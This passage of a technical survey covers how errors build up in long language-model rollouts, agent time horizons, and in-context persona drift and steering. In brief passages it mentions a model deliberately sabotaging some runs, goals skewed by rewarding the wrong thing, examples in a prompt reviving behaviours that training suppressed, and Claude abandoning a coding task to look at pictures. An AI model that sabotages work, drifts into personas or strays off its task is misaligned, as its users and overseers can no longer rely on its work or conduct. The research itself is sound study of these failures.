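By the same formula, the success rate falls to $s$ at a length of $\ln s/\ln(1-e)$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step then bring large gains in length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the length that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693, though it looks like slow progress on a short test. So even if the argument is right, it sets no fixed limit on useful length.

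The exponential error-compounding argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats the last two assumptions as empirical questions about trained systems. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, objects that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up.

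Changing any one of the assumptions changes the forecast a lot:

- **Rate.** If the error rate starts at zero and rises steadily to 0.002 at step 1,000, the success rate there is still 37%. If the rise continues, success at 2,000 steps is 2%, compared with 14% for a constant rate of 0.001.
- **Independence.** If half of all rollouts have an error rate of 0.002 and the other half never err, the average rate starts at 0.001, but 57% of rollouts get through 1,000 steps.
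- **Recovery.** If a model goes wrong with probability 0.001 per step and repairs the damage with probability 0.05 per step, its chance of being on the right track settles at 0.05/0.051, or 98%, however long it continues.

### What imitation learning guarantees

Learning theorists studied how errors accumulate before large language models existed, in work on imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action. Pretraining is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens and the expert is whatever produced the text.

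The difficulty is that the demonstrations cover only situations that the expert gets into. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from a well-known bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose that a task has $H$ steps worth one point each, and that in the expert's situations the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step. An error at step $h$ may take the learner somewhere no demonstration covers, where it could lose all the remaining points. The expected loss is then at most

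$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-h+1) = \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.055 points for 10 steps and 5.05 points for 100. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make an error, and the other from the number of points each error can lose. A learner that recovered at once would lose only 0.01 points over 10 steps and 0.1 over 100. Ross and Bagnell showed that the quadratic growth occurs in some tasks, including one with only three states.

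Foster and colleagues remove much of this dependence for learners trained by log loss, the loss that language models use. Added up over a demonstration, the log loss is the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete rollouts. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes the expert, using $n$ demonstrations, and that total reward lies between 0 and $R$. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

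$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of steps. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014 for an output of any length. The proof uses the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a rollout. Until their first disagreement they have been in the same situations, so this chance is the same along the learner's path as along the expert's. The proof therefore avoids the usual loosening of the bound when moving from the expert's path to the learner's.

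The guarantee requires the set of candidates to contain the expert, a condition called realizability. It also requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. The result depends on how the reward is given and whether the expert is deterministic. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows in the worst case.

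| Expert | One score for the whole output | Up to one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Does not grow with $H$ | In proportion to $H$ |
| Random | Does not grow with $H$ | In proportion to $H^2$ |

People continue the same text in different ways, so the second row applies to language models. With a random expert, the shortfall also shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount, the $H^2$ in the table falls to $H$.

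Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks. The imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did grow when the task was to close a series of brackets in the right order. This is probably because longer bracket sequences need a more complex expert, which makes $\ln|\Pi|$ larger. Longer text may similarly be harder to model, as well as giving a language model more chances to err.

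Realizability is the least plausible condition, since no model can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without it, the error can again depend on length. In the paper's example, the best available model is within $\epsilon^2$ of the true distribution in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training by log loss instead selects a model whose distance grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2 H$. If $\epsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and $H$ is 1,000 tokens, that distance could be roughly 0.1.

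Rohatgi and colleagues found that another estimator avoids this growth, but it is impractical to compute. They also proved that no training objective that sums a loss over tokens can avoid this growth in general. For one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

Generating one token at a time does not by itself make a long output fail, but training with log loss does not guarantee success when the model is imperfect. These results are worst-case limits on how well a learner imitates, so the error rate of a particular model still has to be measured, especially if it has since gone through reinforcement learning.

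### Hazard rates in agent tasks

Much of the data on long tasks comes from METR, which gives AI agents software tasks and records how long people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate explained METR's early results well. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given success so far, and here each step is a minute of human working time. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Their ratio, 0.25, was within the margin of error of the predicted 0.32.

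People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long. Their actual rate was above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon $T$, the success rate at length $t$ is

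$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls over the task if $k$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives:

| $k$ | Success on a 4-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
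| 0.37 | 31% | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds |

The last entry is absurd as a description of people, so the formula is unreliable far from the data. Ord reports that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this reliability are "deeply uncertain".

A more basic objection is that tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length therefore cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose a model's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard on each. Its overall success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard fitted to the one-hour rate would predict only 4% on four-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because the runs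 that last longer are mostly on the easier tasks, not because the model becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs of each task can help. If tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulties, the chance that two independent runs both succeed on a task of length $t$ is

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

where $k$ now describes the hazard within a task. In the example, two runs both succeed on 36% of one-hour tasks, which is the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, so $k$ is 1. If the hazard rose within tasks with $k = 2$, the matching length would be 85 minutes.

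Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the newer of two datasets, the estimated hazard rose for nine of ten frontier models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even a clear result would also depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, calculate chains of numbers, where each step multiplied the previous number and then added to the result. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when the chain continued to step 48. In a replication with different sampling settings, the failure rate on steps 19–24 was 1.8% in the short chains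 and 13.4% in the long ones.

Most of this came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain doubled to 96 steps, and the longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. The hazard at a given step therefore depends on the length of the whole task, so a forecaster cannot simply extend a curve measured on short tasks.

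For both models, failures also accumulated faster in the second half of at least some long chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, its failure rate returned to the level of short chains. Developers who can check intermediate results could therefore make long tasks more reliable by restarting the model from a checked result, although the experiment doesn't show whether the failure rate fell because the lists were shorter or because the earlier reasoning was missing.

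Human working time is also an uneven measure of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

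This uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Multi-hour tasks are clearly within reach, but the exact horizon of a current model is too uncertain to base a hazard forecast on.

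### When earlier errors cause later ones

We cannot tell from horizon data why a model fails. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the constant-rate assumption failed here too.

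To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer context itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may update on a context full of mistakes and make another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

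A simple calculation shows how this feedback can build up. Suppose that the error rate is 2% after a clean history and rises by $b$ times the share of errors so far. The share $f$ then settles where $f = 0.02 + bf$, so

$$f = \frac{0.02}{1-b}$$

This is 4% if $b$ is 0.5 and 20% if $b$ is 0.9. If $b$ is close to 1, errors eventually take over.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, cannot cause the first error. It therefore does not affect the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins. If the chance of an error at each step rises before any error has occurred, the rise must have another cause, such as the length of the context. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where errors can be tolerated or repaired, because it raises the error rate when the model needs to recover.

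The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of a plausible continuation, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context may have weakened the influence of past turns. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

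Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. The largest models without it failed beyond six additions. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about 0.0001 per step, the lower of the two rates in the opening example. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, but they show that the error rate in LeCun's formula can become very small.

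### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A long rollout can fail in the same way every time or differently in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a model at least 30 times on each problem and splitting its error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the scatter of the runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance.

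For coding tasks, each unit test is scored 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose a task has ten tests and two models each fail two of them on average. The first model always fails the same two, so its error of 0.2 is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second fails each test at random in 20% of its runs. Its squared bias is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and its variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so its incoherence is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$. The first model probably has a systematic misunderstanding of some part of the task, while the second can pass every test but doesn't do so reliably.

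Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Problem difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on harder problems, so Hägele and colleagues also compared the longer half of the runs on each problem with the shorter half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

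That rules out differences between problems as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the scatter. A run that goes wrong early may become both longer and more erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so reasoning for longer is not harmful in itself.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. Larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

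Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Averaging the outputs of $E$ runs divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. Averaging four runs would reduce the second model's error in the coding example from 0.2 to 0.08, but the first model's error would stay at 0.2. An agent cannot average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

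Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure only partly supports this. For a single pass-or-fail outcome, incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that deliberately sabotaged one run in ten and succeeded in the others would score as highly incoherent, at 0.9. Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had well-specified goals. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

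### Telling the accounts apart on a new model

Three experiments can distinguish these explanations. They need tasks in which someone can check each step, and the ability to save a run and restart it from any point.

| Explanation | Hazard of a first error, by step | Errors planted in the history | Repeated runs from a correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent errors | Flat | No effect | Same hazard from every prefix |
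| Tasks of unequal difficulty | Falls overall, flat within each task | No effect | Hazard differs between tasks only |
| Harm from a long context | Rises | No worse than a correct history of equal length | Higher hazard from later prefixes |
| Self-conditioning | Flat until an error occurs | Accuracy falls as errors increase | No effect until an error occurs |

**Plotting the hazard against the step number shows whether it changes during a rollout.** The hazard in each block of steps is the number of runs that first fail in that block divided by the number that had survived until then. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail in the first 100 steps and 135 of the remaining 900 fail in the next 100, the hazard has risen from 10% to 15%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Runs that end early for another reason count among the survivors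 only until they end.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the hazard $h_i(t)$ of run $i$ at step $t$ as

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^\top\beta$$

where $\alpha_t$ gives the shape over time and $X_i$ holds features of the run, such as the model or the test condition. In that study the event was an agent's decision to end a 20-step episode by making a claim, but the method works equally well for errors. Including a separate term for each task helps prevent differences in difficulty from looking like a falling hazard. Following Zhao, the experimenter should also give the same task at two lengths and compare results at a checkpoint common to both.

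**Planting errors in the history** means testing the model on histories of equal length and format in which, for example, 0%, 10% and 50% of the answers are wrong. The difference in accuracy between the correct and faulty histories measures self-conditioning. Comparing a short correct history with a long one measures the harm from length. The history should contain earlier reasoning only if the model will have access to it in normal use. If the task allows corrections, the same runs also show how often the model repairs a planted error, which is the recovery rate that LeCun's formula leaves out.

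**Repeat runs from the same prefix.** Save many runs at, say, step 500, and continue each one 20 times. If half of all continuations succeed and the prefixes make no difference, chance alone will spread the success rates of the prefixes with a standard deviation of 0.11. Suppose that the observed figure is 0.30. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves

$$0.30^2 - 0.11^2 \approx 0.08$$

A pass-or-fail outcome with even odds has a variance of 0.25, so about a third of the variance was already determined by step 500. If all the runs are attempts at the same task, that third comes from differences in their first 500 steps. Repeating the measurement at earlier and later steps shows when runs go wrong, and therefore where a check or a restart would help most.

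## Predicting how behaviour shifts as the context grows

Other things in a context besides earlier errors can change what a model writes next. After a few answers in a pirate's voice, a model will usually give the next one in the same voice, and a few examples in the prompt can be enough for it to learn a new task. Researchers call this in-context learning. To predict it, we need a rule that relates the text so far to what the model does next.

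### The context as evidence

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. Every document in a pretraining corpus has properties that the text doesn't state, such as its author, its topic or the task it carries out. Anyone who had to guess the next word would do better by working these out first. On this account, pretraining produces a model whose predictions behave as if it did so. Write $c$ for a possible value of the hidden variable, $x$ for the context and $y$ for what comes next:

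$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

The weights here belong to possible sources of the text, not to regions of parameter space as in the theory of training.

Suppose there are only two possible sources, a persona $c$ and the usual assistant $c'$, and that the $N$ examples in the context are independent once the source is known. In log-odds, the evidence then simply adds up:

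$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{p(x_i \mid c')}$$

If the persona would give an answer with probability 0.90 and the assistant with probability 0.55, that answer adds $\ln(0.90/0.55)$, or about 0.5 nats. With examples that all add the same amount, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the probability follows an S-curve. A persona with a prior probability of 1% starts at −4.6 nats, so it needs 4.6/0.5, or about nine examples, to reach 50%:

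| Examples | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the persona | 1% | 11% | 36% | 60% | 92% | 99.6% |

Lowering the persona's prior from 1% to 0.1% delays the point at which it reaches 50% by fewer than five examples, to 14. Inconsistent examples delay it more. If one answer in ten is the one the persona would avoid, the average evidence per example drops to 0.29 nats, and a persona with a 1% prior reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of nine.

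*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula with separate terms for the prior and for how efficiently a model learns from examples. This separation is relevant to fine-tuning that makes a behaviour rarer without changing how well the model recognises it. The formula was as accurate as existing scaling laws on GPT-2 models, and on instruction-tuned models it predicted when examples in the prompt would bring back behaviours that later training had suppressed.

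### Fitting the curve to real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put examples and activation steering into one formula. Steering changes a model's internal activity directly. They took the average activity for answers that match a persona, subtracted the average for answers that don't, and added the difference to the model's activity with a chosen strength $m$. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activity, this should shift the log-odds by a constant amount whatever the context, just as a change in the prior would. The formula is

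$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the log-odds before any examples or steering and $a$ is the effect of steering. The exponent allows for the fact that later examples add less than earlier ones. Previous measurements had found that the benefit of the $n$-th example shrinks roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, and adding up such benefits gives $N^{1-\alpha}$. An ideal Bayesian with independent examples would have $\alpha = 0$, so this part of the formula comes from observation, not from Bayes' rule. The curve is then a proper S only when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$.

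Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $b = -4.6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the crossing comes after about nine examples, as before, but the probability after 14 is 85% instead of 92%. If steering at strength 1 adds 2 nats, it moves the crossing to four examples, and steering at strength −1 moves it to 15.

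The tests used five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and the view that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as the persona would. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the persona's answer ("Yes" or "No") to a new question, averaged over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others.

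| Model | Parameters | Correlation of predicted and measured probabilities | Correlation for the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 0.98 | not given |

The largest model needed far fewer examples than the others, often only a few. The formula also worked for classifying financial news with swapped sentiment labels (0.96), and somewhat less well for personas the model already favoured (0.87).

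These are good fits, although a correlation of 0.98 still allows typical errors of about 8 percentage points if the measured probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4. The held-out results came from new steering strengths, often between strengths used in the fit, so they don't show that a curve fitted to 20 examples would predict behaviour after 100. The formula failed under strong steering, which pushed the answers towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", and steering had no clear effect on one other model, phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many sets of examples, so a single conversation can cross much earlier or later.

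### Memorising or generalising in context

The formula takes the possible sources as given, but which ones a model can infer depends on its training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this as well in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of artificial task. In the simplest, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the model has to predict the next ball.

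Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%, and that five of the ten balls in the context are red. A model that has memorised the urns can calculate that the second is about four times as likely as the first, and so gives the next ball a 0.40 probability of being red. A model that has learned a general method, which allows for any mixture of colours, gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.50. Both calculations are Bayesian, but the first uses a prior over only the training urns and the second uses a prior over all possible urns.

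Wurgaft and colleagues predict the model's output as a weighted average of the two. The log-odds of memorising over generalising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is now the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in average loss on the training distribution, and the last term is the extra complexity of memorising. They estimated complexity by writing each method as a program, together with any data it needs, and measuring how small the files became under compression. At equal odds,

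$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding urns should delay the switch, as adding rules should in Carroll and colleagues' regression task. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss advantage delays the switch by a factor of $4^2 = 16$.

They fitted only three constants for each setting, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. Across 72 variations in network width, context length and task dimension, the formula explained 97% of the variance in outputs on linear regression. On the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97, and on a classification task the average agreement was 0.92. The networks were small, with hidden layers typically 256 or 512 units wide. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the fit captured as a lower penalty for complexity.

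The formula resembles the free energy account that Carroll and colleagues applied to the same regression task, but it measures complexity without needing a trained network. It may also explain why models trained on many rules never switched to memorising, which their account left open. If evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of steps, the switch may lie far beyond the end of training. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that outputs moved slowly towards memorising even when there were many urns. Their predicted switching times matched the observed ones well, except for the two latest switches.

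Competition between only two methods may be specific to these tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task that a model could solve either from memory or from the context. After long training, the model used a hybrid of the two, which shared some circuitry with the in-context method and helped that method form. A forecaster who considered only the two obvious methods would have missed the hybrid.

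### The martingale test

A good fit to an S-curve is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because many processes produce S-curves. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Given $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one:

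$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

This is the martingale property. It means that a predictor can't learn anything, on average, from data that it has made up itself.

Take a Bayesian who starts with no preference about a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten flips. The forecast for heads is 8/12, or 0.667. If the Bayesian now imagines another flip and counts it as real, the forecast becomes 9/13 after heads and 8/13 after tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

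$$0.667 \times 0.692 + 0.333 \times 0.615 = 0.667$$

so the forecast hasn't moved. A language model that went to 0.80 after heads and 0.60 after tails would have an average of 0.733. It would have become more confident in heads without any new information.

Falck and colleagues gave models 50 coin flips and had each write many continuations. They checked whether the average flip stayed the same along the continuation and whether earlier flips predicted later changes, then compared the results with a Bayesian calculation. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. Most models passed when the continuations were 25 flips long, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent at 100 flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models tested on a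 made-up clinical task about symptoms and disease, and both failed.

A third check was whether the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank with more data at the known rate for a Bayesian. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips.

Falck and colleagues point out that the failures on long continuations could have a fairly mundane cause. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of ceasing to treat the text as coin flips, it will have done so in 22% of continuations after 25 flips and in 63% after 100. They therefore put more weight on short continuations. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but don't measure how large an error someone would make by assuming it.

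Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, concede the negative result and measure that error. After 256 coin flips, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions was only 0.014 nats per flip higher than that of the ideal Bayesian forecast, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.008 higher. But by that point counting frequencies works just as well, so the comparison is more informative with less data. After four draws from four symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were much closer to the Bayesian forecast than to raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols a probability of zero. Yet frequencies calculated after adding one to each count matched the model's predictions about as well as the Bayesian forecast did. Adding one is itself a Bayesian rule with a slightly different prior, but it is also simple arithmetic, so the result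 is only weak evidence about whether models infer authors or personas.

Chlon and colleagues also traced much of the variation caused by reordering the examples to the way a transformer encodes position. This variation fell about 21-fold when they restarted the position numbers at each example. Small transformers trained without any position encoding gave the same prediction for every order.

Their measure is less useful for predicting behaviour because it can be small even when the order of the examples changes the model's probabilities a lot. If the right probability is 0.5 and the model gives 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the order, the average extra loss is only 0.02 nats, although the two probabilities differ by 20 percentage points. Near the middle of an S-curve, the order of the examples could determine which persona the model adopts.

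Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. On one question from a common-sense benchmark, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five separately drawn answers removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

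Settling is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient, because a forecast can be stable on average and still respond wrongly to particular answers. Settling didn't make the model more accurate either. Taking the most frequent answer in the long list gave 50% accuracy on the common-sense questions, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Starting with five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%. So the first few answers in a rollout can make the final result less accurate, even if the later ones look consistent.

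### Persona drift

Suppose a model gives a persona a weight of 1% and samples its answers from its own probabilities. If its inference is coherent, the martingale property keeps the average weight across rollouts at 1% as the model reads its own output. Each answer adds evidence for or against the persona, so any single rollout eventually settles one way or the other. About one rollout in a hundred ends up in the persona, and the rest move further away from it. A drift that affects most conversations needs some other cause, such as what the user writes or a failure of the martingale property.

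Developers often create such a failure by lowering the sampling temperature, which exaggerates the model's preferences. At a temperature of 0.6, the model picks an answer to which it assigns 60% probability about 66% of the time. If it treats those answers as ordinary evidence in later predictions, the preference will grow.

Drift is common in practice. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds. One explanation, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows because it makes up a shrinking share of what the model attends to. Experiments can distinguish this explanation from the evidence account. If the system prompt merely fades, the model should return to its default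 behaviour, and the conversation's length should matter more than its content. If the conversation acts as evidence, the model should move towards whatever source would best explain it.

Results from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) favour the second explanation for at least some conversations. The paper tracked a direction in models' internal activity that separates the usual assistant from other characters, across 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when a user was working through emotional problems or discussing AI self-awareness. Conversations of similar length thus had very different effects, and the movement was away from the default, a pattern that fading instructions alone would not produce.

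Models can drift in long sessions even when the topic is quiet. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in very long coding sessions, one of which had 9,643 agent steps, and found it in models from many developers. Some of the 23 models drifted almost immediately, others only after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Neither the model family nor whether the model reasons before answering predicted the size of the drift. Replacing the earlier context with a summary didn't reliably reset the drift, which suggests that length isn't the only cause. A summary shortens the context but can preserve the evidence that caused the drift. In Bayesian terms, models with different priors and different rates of learning should start to drift at different times, but nobody appears to have estimated those two quantities beforehand and used them to predict when drift would start.

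### Critical windows

Behaviour can also change suddenly rather than drift gradually. In a demonstration by Anthropic, Claude abruptly stopped coding and began to look at pictures of Yellowstone National Park. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) offers a theory of such sudden changes based on critical windows, which are short stretches of a rollout in which some feature of the final output becomes settled.

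The theory treats a model's outputs as a mixture of groups, such as stories about cats, stories about dogs and stories without pets. Suppose we delete the last $t$ tokens of a finished cat story and the model writes a new ending. If $t$ is small, the story is still about a cat. If the cut comes after "my pet" but before "cat", the new story may be about a dog. If the cut comes at the beginning, the new story can be about anything.

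To make this exact, Li and colleagues use the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let $A$ be the cat stories and $B$ the larger group of all pet stories. A cut satisfies the theorem if two conditions hold for the text that remains:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A_t, B_t) \le \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(B_t, \text{rest}_t) \ge 1 - \epsilon^2$$

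The opening of a cat story must look almost like the opening of any pet story, yet be easy to tell apart from the opening of a story without pets. The regenerated stories then have almost the same distribution as pet stories in general, with a distance of at most

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

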